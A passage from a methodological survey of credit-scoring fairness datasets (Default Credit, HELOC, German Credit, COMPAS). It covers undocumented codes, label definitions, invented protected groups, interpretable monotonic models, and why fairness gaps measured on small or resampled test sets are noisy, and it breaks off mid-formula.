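Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions*, a tutorial for an open-source fairness toolkit, shows the first five rows of the file. The first client, here called Mei, is a married 24-year-old woman with a university education and a credit limit of NT$20,000. Her record follows in calendar order.

| | April | May | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
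| Repayment status | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bill (NT$) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 689 | 3,102 | 3,913 |
| Payment (NT$) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 689 | 0 |

Mei's first bill was NT$689 in July. She paid exactly that in August, so payments seem to settle the previous month's bill. Her bill was NT$3,102 in August and NT$3,913 in September, when she paid nothing. Her account is labeled a default.

Mei's status code for August is 2, which is supposed to mean a payment two months late, but she had just paid her only earlier bill in full. The code makes more sense if it refers to the August bill, none of which she paid in September.

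The other four printed rows also fit this reading. In them, a month's status is 2 where the client paid none of that month's bill in the following month, 0 where the client paid part of it, and −1 where the client paid all of it. The fifth client, for example, has a status of −1 for July and paid NT$36,681 in August towards a July bill of NT$35,835.

If the September status describes how clients handled their September bills in October, it overlaps with the month of the label, and a bank could not use it in a forecast made at the end of September. The second client is evidence against a complete overlap, because her September status is −1 and she still defaulted. Five rows are too few to settle the question, but a researcher with the file can check all 30,000 clients.

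### Undocumented codes and repeated rows

The five rows also suggest what the missing codes mean. Mei has −2 in months with no bill, and every 0 that can be checked against the following month belongs to a client who paid part of the bill, so 0 seems to mark clients who carry debt from month to month. Kang and Ma call them "revolvers" and consider them riskier than people who use cards mainly to pay for things.

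Three of the seven education codes in the data are missing from the official table, as is one marital status code. Hugging Face's *Default of Credit Card Clients Dataset* labels education codes 5 and 6 "unknown" but leaves the third unexplained. *fairret* dropped 522 clients, 123 of them because their education was "others" and the rest because they had undocumented values. It can't have dropped clients for undocumented repayment status values, since that would have removed all five clients above.

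Neither Yeh and Lien nor the UCI page mentions repeated rows. Every client has a different ID number, so researchers can find duplicates only if they drop that column before searching. Matching rows aren't necessarily errors, since two people with unused cards could share all 23 values. But if one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a model can predict the second correctly by memorizing the first.

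### Repayment status as a number or as categories

Researchers have to decide whether the status codes are amounts or names. A logistic regression that treats them as amounts assumes

log-odds of default = a + b × status + other terms

so each step up the scale multiplies the odds of default by the same factor. If going from one month late to two doubles the odds, the model must also double them from −2 to −1 and again from −1 to 0. Someone who pays part of a bill would then have four times the odds of someone with no bill, whether or not the data support that. Decision trees are less affected, because they use only the order of the codes and can split the scale in several places.

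Treating each code as a category removes the assumption but adds many features. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) ended up with 81 features in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*. You get the same number by leaving out sex, keeping the 14 numerical features, and giving every other column one yes-or-no feature for each code except one. Of the 81, 58 describe repayment status. Rare codes then apply to few clients, and the model can rate someone six months late as safer than someone five months late.

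Fairlearn treats the status as ordered numbers. Le Quy and colleagues treat it as a category. For part of their analysis, they reduce it to "pay duly", one to three months late, and more than three months late, which leaves no obvious place for −2 and 0. A reasonable compromise would be one feature for months late and separate yes-or-no features for having no bill and for paying only part of it.

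### Existing customers, not applicants

Everyone in the dataset already had a credit card. A model trained on it could help a bank decide whom to call about a late payment or whose credit limit to cut. The model could not score new applicants, because they have no six-month record with the bank and most of its inputs would be missing.

*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* shows how much a boosted-tree model loses when it is retrained with one feature removed at a time. The paper uses its own names for the features.

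| Feature removed | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.770 |
| Bill statement | 0.760 |
| Funding amount | 0.755 |
| Previous payment | 0.740 |
| Credit history | 0.658 |

Accuracy also fell from 81.2% to 76.9% without credit history, which appears to be the paper's name for repayment status. Predicting that nobody defaults is 77.9% accurate on the full dataset.

Many descriptions of the data blur this distinction. Fairlearn's data loader describes the label as "whether an applicant defaulted on credit loan", though its tutorial states that it has no data on loan defaults and uses card defaults as a stand-in.

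The credit limit also reflects an earlier decision by the bank. Le Quy and colleagues found that clients with higher limits defaulted less often, as we would expect if the bank gave larger limits to people it trusted. A model that uses the limit therefore partly copies the bank's past judgment, including any bias in it. As in the German file, applicants the bank refused are missing, although there may have been fewer of them than usual during the boom.

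### The gap between men and women

Le Quy and colleagues report that 24.2% of the men and 20.8% of the women defaulted. With this many clients, the standard error of the 3.4-point difference is about half a point, so the difference is far too large to be chance. It is still small compared with the differences in base rate between black and white defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS file (12 points) and between younger and older borrowers in German Credit (15 points).

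*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* tested six models, trained without sex as a feature, against six definitions of fairness. Only three of the 36 tests found a significant difference between women and men at the 5% level. About two would be expected by chance even if every model were perfectly fair, though the tests are related, so this is a rough guide. The paper concludes that gender has no significant correlation with default. That is too strong for the full file, where the correlation is weak, at about 0.04, but clearly not zero. (The paper had removed 4,017 clients during cleaning, which may have changed it a little.)

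The paper then repaired the boosted-tree model, which had failed the test for equal selection rates with a p-value of 0.02. Setting every client's previous payment to NT$3,082 raised the p-value to 0.12 and lowered the AUC only from 0.770 to 0.767. The paper takes this as confirmation that its method works, but a p-value of 0.12 means only that the test no longer detects a gap, and it had barely detected one before.

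Any method meant to remove gaps between the sexes will run into this problem here. Suppose a model has the same TPR and the same FPR for men and women. The gap in selection rates is then

(TPR − FPR) × (men's base rate − women's base rate)

With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30%, the gap is 0.4 × 3.4, or about 1.4 percentage points. A paper can report a 50% reduction for a method that cuts the gap to 0.7 points, even though the method changes the decision for very few people. A method that does nothing will also look good. Elzayn and Goldin's identity leads to the same conclusion. Men are about 43% of the defaulters and 39% of the other clients, so for any score at least as accurate as giving everyone the base rate, error imbalance and miscalibration total at most about 0.008. The same calculation gives about 0.03 for COMPAS.

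Fairlearn's tutorial set out to reproduce a study by Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, but used the Taiwanese data because the study's loan data are not public. To widen the gap between men and women, Fairlearn added an invented "interest rate" feature. It drew the values at random around 0 for clients who paid and around 2 for those who defaulted, with a standard deviation of 1 for men and 2 for women. With a cutoff of 1, this feature alone misclassifies 16% of men and 31% of women.

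The tutorial states that the feature is synthetic, and using such a feature is a sensible way to teach the software. But the model's success at predicting default is not evidence about real lending, because the feature was calculated from the label. The gap that the tutorial then reduces is also not evidence about how the bank treated women.

Because the gap is small, researchers can use this file to check whether a fairness method leaves a model mostly unchanged, as it should, when there is little to correct. They should report the gap before correction, in percentage points, so that readers can see how much there was to remove.

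The gap matters less in research that doesn't depend on who defaults. The catalogue by Fabris and colleagues lists several papers on fair clustering, which groups clients while keeping the sexes balanced in each group. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* studies how a company can estimate the difference in selection rates between men and women when it doesn't know its customers' sex. Its method estimates the share of women among the people a model flags and among those it doesn't, without trying to identify individual women. Researchers can then check the estimates against the dataset's sex column.

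Papers also differ in which outcome they treat as positive. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* recodes the label so that 1 means no default, the reverse of Le Quy and colleagues' choice. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) gives the positive class as "default payment (value 0)", although 0 means no default in the original file. A reader can't tell whether a true positive there is someone who defaulted or someone who paid.

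*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses the data without any fairness analysis. It calls the demographic columns "coarse and Taiwan-specific" and adds that the regulations it considers don't apply in Taiwan. The first objection is fair for education and marital status, which have catch-all and undefined codes, but weaker for sex, where the main limitation is the small difference in default rates between men and women.

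## HELOC: credit bureau records with no protected attributes

Because HELOC has no column for sex, race or age, some researchers invent groups to compare. It is otherwise easier to work with than the other three datasets, since its two outcomes are almost equally common and FICO published a guide to its codes. Its main weaknesses are that FICO never disclosed how it selected the applicants and that one of the 23 features is itself a risk score.

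### The loans and FICO's contest

A home equity line of credit lets a homeowner borrow against the equity in their home, up to a set limit and over an agreed period. Equity is the value of the home minus what the owner still owes on it. If Carol's house is worth $400,000 and she owes $250,000 on her mortgage, she has $150,000 of equity. She can draw money when she needs it, as with a credit card but often at a lower interest rate. People mostly use these loans for large expenses such as education, home improvements or medical bills, according to Kurzelewski and Radzikowski in *Heloc credits*.

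FICO announced its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge on December 7, 2017. Quartz reported that FICO's existing scores came with reasons, such as too little time since the applicant last opened a credit line, but that deep learning did not supply them. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to explain refusals. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explain in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that lenders can either give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them.

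Giving customers reasons does not always help them. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes messages that a credit agency might send to one customer, praising her for using little credit but warning her that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. She can't tell from these messages whether to borrow more or less.

The contest's winners came from IBM, Duke University and New York University. According to FICO, the winning team did best in an evaluation of how long its explanations took to read and how useful they were to a data scientist who knew the field but could not see the model's prediction. That test is sensible for people who build credit models, but it doesn't show whether the explanations would help Carol.

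### What the columns record

The file has 10,459 rows, one per application. FICO labels 5,459 of them (52%) "Bad" and 5,000 "Good". All 23 features come from credit bureau reports, in which "trade" means a credit account.

| Subject | Columns | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | ExternalRiskEstimate | A risk score, with higher values for safer applicants |
| Age of accounts | MSinceOldestTradeOpen, MSinceMostRecentTradeOpen, AverageMInFile | Months since the oldest and newest accounts opened, and average age |
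| Number and type of accounts | NumTotalTrades, NumSatisfactoryTrades, NumTradesOpeninLast12M, PercentInstallTrades | All accounts, those in good standing, recent ones, and the percentage that are instalment loans |
| Late payments | NumTrades60Ever2DerogPubRec, NumTrades90Ever2DerogPubRec, PercentTradesNeverDelq, MSinceMostRecentDelq, MaxDelq2PublicRecLast12M, MaxDelqEver | Accounts ever 60 or 90 days late, the percentage never late, time since the last late payment, and codes for the worst one |
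| Credit inquiries | MSinceMostRecentInqexcl7days, NumInqLast6M, NumInqLast6Mexcl7days | Recent checks by lenders, some leaving out the last seven days |
| Current debt | NetFractionRevolvingBurden, NetFractionInstallBurden, NumRevolvingTradesWBalance, NumInstallTradesWBalance, NumBank2NatlTradesWHighUtilization, PercentTradesWBalance | Card debt relative to limits, instalment debt relative to the original loans, and accounts with money owing |

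None of these columns records income, the value of the house or the amount the applicant asked for. Yet *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) lists income levels and loan-to-value ratios (the size of a loan relative to the value of the house) among the features. This mistake doesn't affect the paper's experiments, which use ten columns that do exist. *Text Serialization and Their Relationship with the Conventional Paradigms* (2024) also lists the loan-to-value ratio. The mistake may date from the dataset's release, when Quartz reported that the data would include available collateral.

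A lender would want to know Carol's income and her home's value. A model trained on HELOC uses only data on how she has handled earlier debts, so no recourse method tested on the dataset can recommend that she earn more or ask for a smaller loan.

### What "Bad" means

A borrower is "Bad" if she fell at least 90 days behind on a payment at any point in the account's first two years. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) defines a "Good" borrower as one who made every payment within 90 days of its due date, so someone who regularly pays 60 days late is "Good".

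FICO counts a borrower who makes every payment on time as "Good", even if she still owes $40,000 after two years. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* and *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) are among several papers that instead describe the task as predicting whether applicants will repay their account within two years.

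*Feature Responsiveness Scores* and *TIP* (2017) place the late payment in the past two years, which suggests that the period came before the application. If it did, the label would cover some of the same months as the features about recent late payments, and a model could partly infer the label from its inputs. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) describes the payment as "more than 90 days overdue" within 24 months, which is nearly right.

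The worst error is in *Text Serialization*, which describes the label as the lender's decision to approve or reject the applicant. The label actually records how borrowers behaved, so a model trained on it learns to predict that behavior rather than imitate the lender.

FICO describes the rows as applications, but a lender can observe late payments only on accounts it opened. The file therefore probably contains only approved applicants, which would give it the same selective-labels problem as German Credit. In recourse papers, a "rejected" HELOC applicant is someone the researchers' own model rejects, though a real lender probably approved that person.

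### The values −9, −8 and −7

Negative numbers in HELOC are codes. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, quotes FICO's definitions, which come to this:

- −9 means no credit bureau record or no investigation.
- −8 means no usable or valid accounts or inquiries.
- −7 means "condition not met", for example because there were no inquiries or no late payments.

Suppose Carol has never paid late, so her value for months since the last late payment is −7. A researcher fits a logistic regression that treats the column as an ordinary number, and each additional month lowers the log-odds of a bad outcome by 0.02. (This figure is invented.)

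| Applicant | Value in the file | Effect on log-odds | Effect if −7 becomes 84 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol, never late | −7 | +0.14 | −1.68 |
| Late this month | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late five years ago | 60 | −1.20 | −1.20 |

If a model treats the code for Carol's spotless record as a number, it gives her 15% higher odds of a bad outcome than someone who paid late this month. The fitted slope would probably be wrong too, because a group of very safe people at the low end of the scale pulls it towards zero. Decision trees handle these codes better, as they do the status codes in Default Credit.

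The replacement value of 84 comes from Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*. They compared repayment rates and concluded that −7 in this column most likely means no late payment in the past seven years. In the column for months since the last inquiry, FICO defines −7 as "no inquiries", but they concluded that it marks people who had an inquiry within the last seven days. The column excludes those inquiries, so they replaced −7 with 0.

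The number of distinct values in each column supports them. OpenML lists 86 for late payments, which matches 0 to 83 months plus the codes −7 and −8, and 27 for inquiries, which matches 0 to 24 months plus the same two codes. People whose last inquiry was over two years ago must therefore be recorded with a code, and Hind and colleagues suggest in a footnote that it is −8. If they are right, −8 in this column is a favorable value rather than a missing one. For two of their four algorithms, however, they replaced every −8 with the column's median, which would give people with the cleanest inquiry records a typical value.

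A safer approach is to add a yes-or-no feature for each code and set the original column to a fixed value, usually 0, whenever a code applies. Russell, *TIP* and Chen and colleagues all use versions of this. It creates a new difficulty for recourse programs, which could switch on several of these features at once and describe someone who has never paid late and also paid late three months ago. Russell prevents this with a constraint that exactly one state applies:

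(1 if the value is a real number) + (1 if it is −7) + (1 if it is −8) + (1 if it is −9) = 1

In 588 rows every feature is −9. The class counts before and after removing these rows show that 323 of the people were "Bad" and 265 "Good". A model can do no better than guess "Bad" for all of them, which is right 55% of the time. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski give the example of an invented client, John, whose explanation tells him only that he must bring more evidence of his finances.

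Removing the blank rows leaves the −7 and −8 codes in the other 9,871 rows. *Constraint-Reduced MILP* reports a missing-value rate of 5.6%, which equals the share of blank rows, so that figure does not count these codes.

### An unknown screening rule

Chen and colleagues assume that the applicants come from a population already screened as at risk of default. This would explain why half of the borrowers fell 90 days behind, a rate that would be disastrous for a real lender. FICO did not provide the screening rule.

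German Credit also has too many bad loans, but researchers know roughly what share of the bank's loans were bad and can adjust a model's probabilities to match. They can't do this for HELOC because its true base rate is unknown. True and false positive rates measured on HELOC may not carry over to other applicants either. If FICO left out people with excellent credit, for example, the data lacks the good payers who are easiest to classify correctly, and the measured false positive rate would be higher than a lender would see among all its applicants.

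### A risk score among the features

*Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020) reproduces FICO's description of ExternalRiskEstimate as a "consolidated version of risk markers", which means the feature is itself another model's summary of the applicant's risk.

Kurzelewski and Radzikowski could predict this score from the other columns with an average error of 5.5%, so it adds little information to the rest of the file. Their boosted-tree model still relied on it far more than on any other feature. They measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values, which gave 0.086 for the risk score and 0.009 for the next feature, card debt relative to limits. When they retrained the model without the score, importance was spread more evenly across the remaining features, with card debt at 0.025, the percentage of accounts never late at 0.017 and the time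 since the last late payment at 0.013.

Carol learns almost nothing from being told that her risk score is too low, so they left the score out of their final model. Hind and colleagues removed it for the same reason. Models that keep it may predict slightly better, but they partly copy a model that nobody outside the company that built it can inspect.

### Invented protected groups

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* notes that credit bureau data do not explicitly include race. Researchers testing a fairness method on HELOC therefore group people by one of the dataset's features.

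Cavus and Yardimci divide HELOC applicants by the age of their oldest account, calling those with at least 180 months of credit history "privileged" and the rest "unprivileged". This probably partly separates older people from younger ones, but the dataset doesn't include applicants' ages, so nobody can check. An applicant with 170 months of history would also move into the privileged group by waiting ten months.

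Lenders deliberately consider the length of a credit history, which Chen and colleagues report makes up 15% of a FICO score. A gap between these groups therefore shows that the model uses a standard predictor, which people don't usually consider discrimination.

The direction of the gap is also odd. Cavus and Yardimci define a positive prediction as the favourable one and divide the unprivileged group's share of positive predictions by the privileged group's. Before any correction, their three models have ratios of 1.65 to 1.78, so people with short histories would be approved far more often, when one would expect the reverse.

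They most likely coded "Bad" as positive. Their results for Default Credit suggest the same mistake, since the ratio of women's positive prediction rate to men's is as low as 0.57. If positive meant approval, that model would have rejected at least 43% of the women, although 79% of women in the dataset did not default. If the recourse part of the study used the same coding, the changes it recommends for HELOC would move applicants from "Good" to "Bad".

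TableShift splits people into two groups at a risk score of 63. The researchers reason that some marginalised groups in the United States have systematically lower credit scores, so a model should also work for people with low scores. They trained twelve methods on one side of the cutoff and tested them on both. Eight had identical results, with 74.5% accuracy on new people from the training side and 43.1% on the other side.

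Such a tie suggests that all eight models gave everyone the same prediction. The accuracy of a constant prediction changes between groups by exactly the difference in their base rates. TableShift reports the squared difference as 0.0983, and

√0.0983 = 0.314 = 0.745 − 0.431

So the eight methods had learned nothing useful about individual applicants. The large difference in base rates is expected because the researchers grouped applicants by a score designed to predict the outcome.

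Researchers can use invented groups to test whether an algorithm equalises its target rate, or whether a model still works on a population unlike the one it was trained on. Results from these groups are not evidence of how lenders treat women, black applicants or young people.

### Monotonicity and the two-layer model

FICO required a model's predicted risk to move in only one direction as certain features increase, but left some others unconstrained. For instance, more months since the last late payment must never raise the predicted risk. The rule prevents a lender from having to tell an applicant that she would have been approved with a shorter credit history, which Chen and colleagues warn could violate fair lending regulations.

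The data do not always fit the rule. When Bücker and colleagues grouped applicants by months since their last late payment, the default rate did not change in one direction across the groups, so they merged the second and third groups by hand to fit the rule.

Chen and colleagues built the requirement into their model. Their team, which included Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of the COMPAS reanalysis discussed above, won the contest's FICO Recognition Award. They divided each feature into ranges and learned how many points to assign at each threshold. For the external risk estimate, an applicant gets 0.782 points if the value is below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, another 0.595 if below 76 and another 0.768 if below 81. Everyone with an estimate also gets −1.094.

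| External risk estimate | Total points |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | 1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | 1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | 0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or above | −1.094 |

Because the points for each threshold can't be negative, a lower estimate never reduces the predicted risk. The codes −7, −8 and −9 have their own points and aren't part of this ordering.

The model then works in two layers. The researchers sorted the features into ten groups, such as the three columns on the age of accounts. In the first layer, a small model for each group k adds up the points of its features and turns the sum into a risk between 0 and 1:

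r_k = σ(b_k + points from the features in group k)

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, and b_k is a constant. The second layer combines the ten risks:

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

None of the weights α can be negative, so a higher risk in one group of features can't lower the final risk. A reader can follow every step of the calculation. In the researchers' online demonstration, one applicant has a 95.2% risk of default. Late payments contribute 1.973 to the sum, and the age of her accounts contributes 1.947. The tool also lists the details that matter most, including that her accounts are on average no more than 48 months old.

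### How little accuracy differs between models

Chen and colleagues compared their model with standard methods over ten rounds, each time training on nine-tenths of the data and testing on the rest. They ran each standard method on FICO's original columns and again on the yes-or-no features they had created from the thresholds. Some of the results follow.

| Model | Accuracy, yes-or-no features | Accuracy, original columns | AUC, yes-or-no features |
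|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | – | 0.806 |
| Single-layer additive model | 73.6% | – | 0.805 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 73.2% | 70.9% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 69.9% | 0.801 |
| Neural network, two layers | 73.1% | 68.4% | 0.800 |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | 72.7% | 69.7% | 0.799 |
| Single decision tree | 71.2% | 70.2% | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 67.9% | 0.757 |

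The transparent model performed at least as well as the black boxes, even though only it was constrained by the monotonicity rules. This is good evidence that a lender with similar data would lose no accuracy by using a model it can explain. The evidence is weaker for other kinds of data, because here a credit bureau has already condensed each applicant's history into 23 meaningful summaries, leaving little more for a neural network to extract.

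The order of the leading methods means very little, because the first six are within 1.1 percentage points of each other, while the accuracy of each varied by about two points from one test set to the next. The lead over XGBoost is 0.6 points, or about six people in a test set of roughly 1,000. Chen and colleagues found their model significantly better than single trees, random forests, another kind of boosted trees and some neural networks, but they don't list XGBoost or logistic regression among them.

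Data preparation affected accuracy more than the choice among those six methods. The yes-or-no features added 2.3 points to XGBoost's accuracy and 4.7 points to the neural network's. Deleting the blank rows also matters. A model that is right for 74% of the other applicants and 55% of the blank rows has an overall accuracy of 72.9%, so deleting those rows raises its score by about a point without improving the model. A new method that beats an old one by a point on HELOC may do so because its data was cleaner.

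Very simple rules also come close in accuracy. Hind and colleagues used an IBM algorithm to find two rules for approving applicants, then rounded the thresholds. An applicant passes if her card debt is at most 60% of her limits, more than 85% of her accounts have never been late, her accounts are on average over four years old and she has had no late payment in the past year. She can also pass under the second rule, which requires card debt of at most 40% of her limits and no inquiry in the past two years. These rules leave out the risk score and predict the label with 71% accuracy. That figure may be slightly too high because Hind and colleagues learned the rules from the whole file, but Chen and colleagues measured the same accuracy for the algorithm on held-out data.

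Bücker and colleagues, however, concluded from the same file that machine learning can predict better than a traditional scorecard and be explained about as well. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski put the best published AUC at around 0.84, compared with about 0.80 for their own model. That gap is much larger than the differences among the leading methods above, but nobody can tell how much of it comes from a better algorithm without knowing which rows and features were used to get 0.84.

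## How small and unbalanced test sets limit fairness comparisons

Two researchers can use the same rows and columns of HELOC and still report different accuracies, because each tests a model on a different random sample of applicants. Fairness gaps vary far more than accuracy. Accuracy is calculated from everyone in the test set, while a gap in true positive rates is calculated only from the people with the bad outcome, split into two groups, one of which may have 33 people on German Credit.

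### The standard error of a fairness gap

Suppose a model would flag a share r of all the people in a group who have the bad outcome, and the test set contains n such people. The measured true positive rate is the average of n independent scores, one per person, each equal to 1 if the model flags that person and 0 if it doesn't. Each score has variance r(1−r), so the measured rate has variance r(1−r)/n.

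The gap is one group's measured rate minus the other's. The groups contain different people, so their errors are independent and the variances add up:

standard error of the gap = √(r₁(1−r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1−r₂)/n₂)

In about 95% of test sets, the measured gap is within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap. The standard error formula treats the trained model as fixed, so it leaves out the variation from training on different people.

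Researchers can easily use the wrong n, because it depends on the metric. For a true positive rate, n includes only the people in the group who have the outcome, and for a false positive rate, only those who don't. It includes everyone in the group only for selection rates. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula for selection rates in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. Their intervals for COMPAS and Adult became wider when they switched to a rate that counts only one class.

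German Credit has 310 people in one coded group and 690 in the other. (Papers often call them women and men, but the codes mix the two.) The groups have 109 and 191 bad loans, so a 30% test set contains about 33 and 57. If the model catches half the bad loans in each group, the standard error is

√(0.25/33 + 0.25/57) = 0.109

and the gap is uncertain by 1.96 × 10.9, or about 21 percentage points in either direction. A measured gap of 15 points would be compatible with no gap at all and with one of 36 points.

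Estimating the difference in true positive rate between two groups to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 768 bad loans in each group, but German Credit has only 300 in total. The requirement comes from solving 1.96 × √(0.5/n) = 0.05, where n is the number of bad loans per group and the true positive rate is assumed to be 50% in both.

The same calculation gives very different results for other datasets and groups. The table uses an assumed true positive rate of 50% for the lending data and the false positive rates ProPublica measured for COMPAS.

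| File and groups | Rate compared | People counted in a 30% test set | Uncertainty, 30% test set | Uncertainty, whole file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, the two coded groups | True positive rate | 33 and 57 | ±21 points | ±12 points |
| German Credit, aged 25 or under and older | True positive rate | 24 and 66 | ±23 points | ±13 points |
| Default Credit, men and women | True positive rate | about 860 and 1,130 | ±4 points | ±2 points |
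| COMPAS, black and white defendants | False positive rate | 539 and 446 | ±6 points | ±3 points |

ProPublica's gap of 21 points is large and based on more than 3,000 black and white defendants without a new arrest, so it is well established even on a 30% test set. Default Credit has four times as many rows as COMPAS, but its gaps are so small that the uncertainty still matters. Equal error rates would produce a difference in selection rates of about 1.4 points there, which is smaller than the uncertainty of about 2 points on a 30% test set.

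German Credit has too few foreign workers with bad loans to compare true positive rates reliably. There are only four, and about a quarter of all possible 30% test sets would contain none of them. In those sets, the group's true positive rate cannot be computed.

Papers usually report the absolute size of a gap, which makes noise look like unfairness. On German Credit, where the standard error is 10.9 points, the measured absolute gap would average about 9 points even for a model with exactly equal true positive rates. Noise can also hide a real gap. If the real gap is 10 points, about one random split in ten will show a gap of less than 2 points.

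### What accuracy means when one class is larger

Class imbalance causes a different problem, because a useless model that always predicts the more common outcome is much more accurate on some datasets than on others.

| File | More common outcome | Accuracy of always predicting it | People in the smaller class | Of these, in a 30% test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, ProPublica's file | No new arrest | 54.9% | 3,251 | 975 |
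| COMPAS with Barenstein's cutoff | No new arrest | 63.8% | 2,253 | 676 |
| German Credit | Good loan | 70.0% | 300 | 90 |
| Default Credit | No default | 77.9% | 6,636 | 1,991 |
| HELOC | "Bad" | 52.2% | 5,000 | 1,500 |

An accuracy of 72% is therefore a strong result on HELOC, a weak one on German Credit and a failure on Default Credit. One solution is to average the true positive rate and the true negative rate (one minus the false positive rate), so that each class counts equally and always predicting one outcome scores 50%. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) includes this measure as the balanced classification rate.

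The way German Credit samples bad loans makes ordinary accuracy even harder to interpret. Suppose we apply a model with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10% to 1,000 borrowers.

| | 30% bad loans, as in the file | 5% bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans flagged | 150 | 25 |
| Good loans flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 68% | 21% |
| Accuracy of the model | 78% | 88% |
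| Accuracy of approving everyone | 70% | 95% |

The second column is close to the real share at the bank, if the original German sources are right. The model is the same in both columns and treats each kind of borrower the same way. In the file, two out of three flags are correct, and the model beats approving everyone by 8 points. At the bank, four out of five flags would be wrong, and the model would be 7 points less accurate than approving everyone. (It could still save money, since a bad loan costs more than a lost customer.)

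### What resampling does to predicted probabilities

Many researchers balance the classes in their training data by copying rows from the smaller class, deleting rows from the larger one, or generating artificial rows that resemble the smaller class.

Default Credit has 3.52 times as many clients who paid as clients who defaulted. Balancing the classes therefore multiplies the odds of default by 3.52 for every kind of client. Someone with a true 20% chance of default has odds of 0.25. Balancing raises these odds to 0.88, so a model trained on the balanced data predicts a 47% chance. In a logistic regression that fits the data well, balancing adds about 1.26 (the logarithm of 3.52) to the intercept and leaves the other coefficients roughly unchanged.

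Resampling hardly changes how the model ranks clients, so the AUC hardly changes either. But the model flags many more people at a cutoff of 50%, because this is equivalent to a cutoff of 22% on the original data. A paper may report that resampling greatly improved the true positive rate when lowering the cutoff would have done the same. Anyone who needs actual probabilities, for instance to set an interest rate, has to divide the predicted odds by 3.52 to undo the effect of resampling.

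Resampling before the train/test split is more harmful because copies of one client can end up on both sides, which causes the same problem as the repeated rows in Default Credit. Copies in the test set also make results look more precise than they are. If a researcher copied the 300 bad loans in German Credit until there were 700 and used these numbers in the formula above, the uncertainty would appear to fall from ±21 points to ±14, even though the data contained no new borrowers.

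Some fairness methods resample people until both groups have the same base rate. This appears to remove the conflict between fairness measures, but only in the resampled data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) cites a 2026 hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which such resampling seemed to produce parity on the usual measures, but data from audit studies still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%.

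### How much results change from one split to another

Friedler and colleagues drew fairness researchers' attention to this problem. They compared ordinary classifiers with four methods for making models fairer, using the same prepared data and splits for every method. The data came from Adult, German Credit, two versions of COMPAS (one for any new arrest, one for violent crime) and a dataset of 118 firefighters who had taken a promotion exam. They repeated each experiment on ten random splits, with two-thirds of the rows for training and one-third for testing.

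The fairness of a single method varied greatly between random splits, and no method was both the fairest and the most accurate on every dataset. Friedler and colleagues said one method might be the best compromise on the Adult dataset with sex as the sensitive attribute, but warned that its fairness varied so much that a user might prefer another method. They recommended that papers report results from a moderate number of random splits instead of one.

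They interpreted the variation as a sign that fairness methods are brittle. Brittleness probably explains some of it, since a method that adjusts a model to its training data can adjust to chance patterns in that data. But a large part must come from the test sets. A test set with a third of the firefighters has only 39 people, and the formula predicts large swings in any comparison of two groups within a sample that small, even if the model never changes.

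Ferrara and colleagues provide numbers to check this. They trained a boosted-tree model on 20 random splits of each file, again with a third of the rows for testing. The standard deviation of accuracy between splits was 2.3 percentage points for German Credit, 0.9 for COMPAS and 0.2 for Adult. For a fixed model with the same accuracy, √(r(1−r)/n) gives 2.3 points for German Credit's 333 test people and 0.9 for COMPAS's roughly 2,400. The number of people tested is therefore enough to explain most of the instability in accuracy, though the match is partly a coincidence. Splits of one file share people, which reduces the spread, while retraining the model increases it. Adult is more stable because its test set is much larger.

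*FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, attributes conflicting results to inconsistent data preparation and splits, and proposes that everyone use the same preparation and split ratio. A common ratio makes papers easier to compare, but it doesn't make the test set larger. Differences in how researchers prepare the data are a source of disagreement separate from chance.

Some software also adds randomness. Narla got different results from identical runs of ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in Fairlearn that makes a model fairer by applying different cutoffs to different groups. For some people the tool chooses between two cutoffs at random, and the random seeds Narla had set for the models did not control this choice. Passing a seed to the tool itself made the results consistent.

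### People whose predictions depend on chance

Models trained on different samples of the same dataset can have similar overall accuracy but make different decisions about the same person. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured how often such models disagree. They split a dataset into training and test rows, then drew 101 new training sets from the training rows, leaving some people out and repeating others. They trained a model on each set and used all 101 models to predict the outcome for the same test people. They repeated the procedure on ten splits.

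For each person they calculated self-consistency, the chance that two of the models, picked at random, agree. If B₀ models predict one outcome and B₁ predict the other, out of B in all, it is

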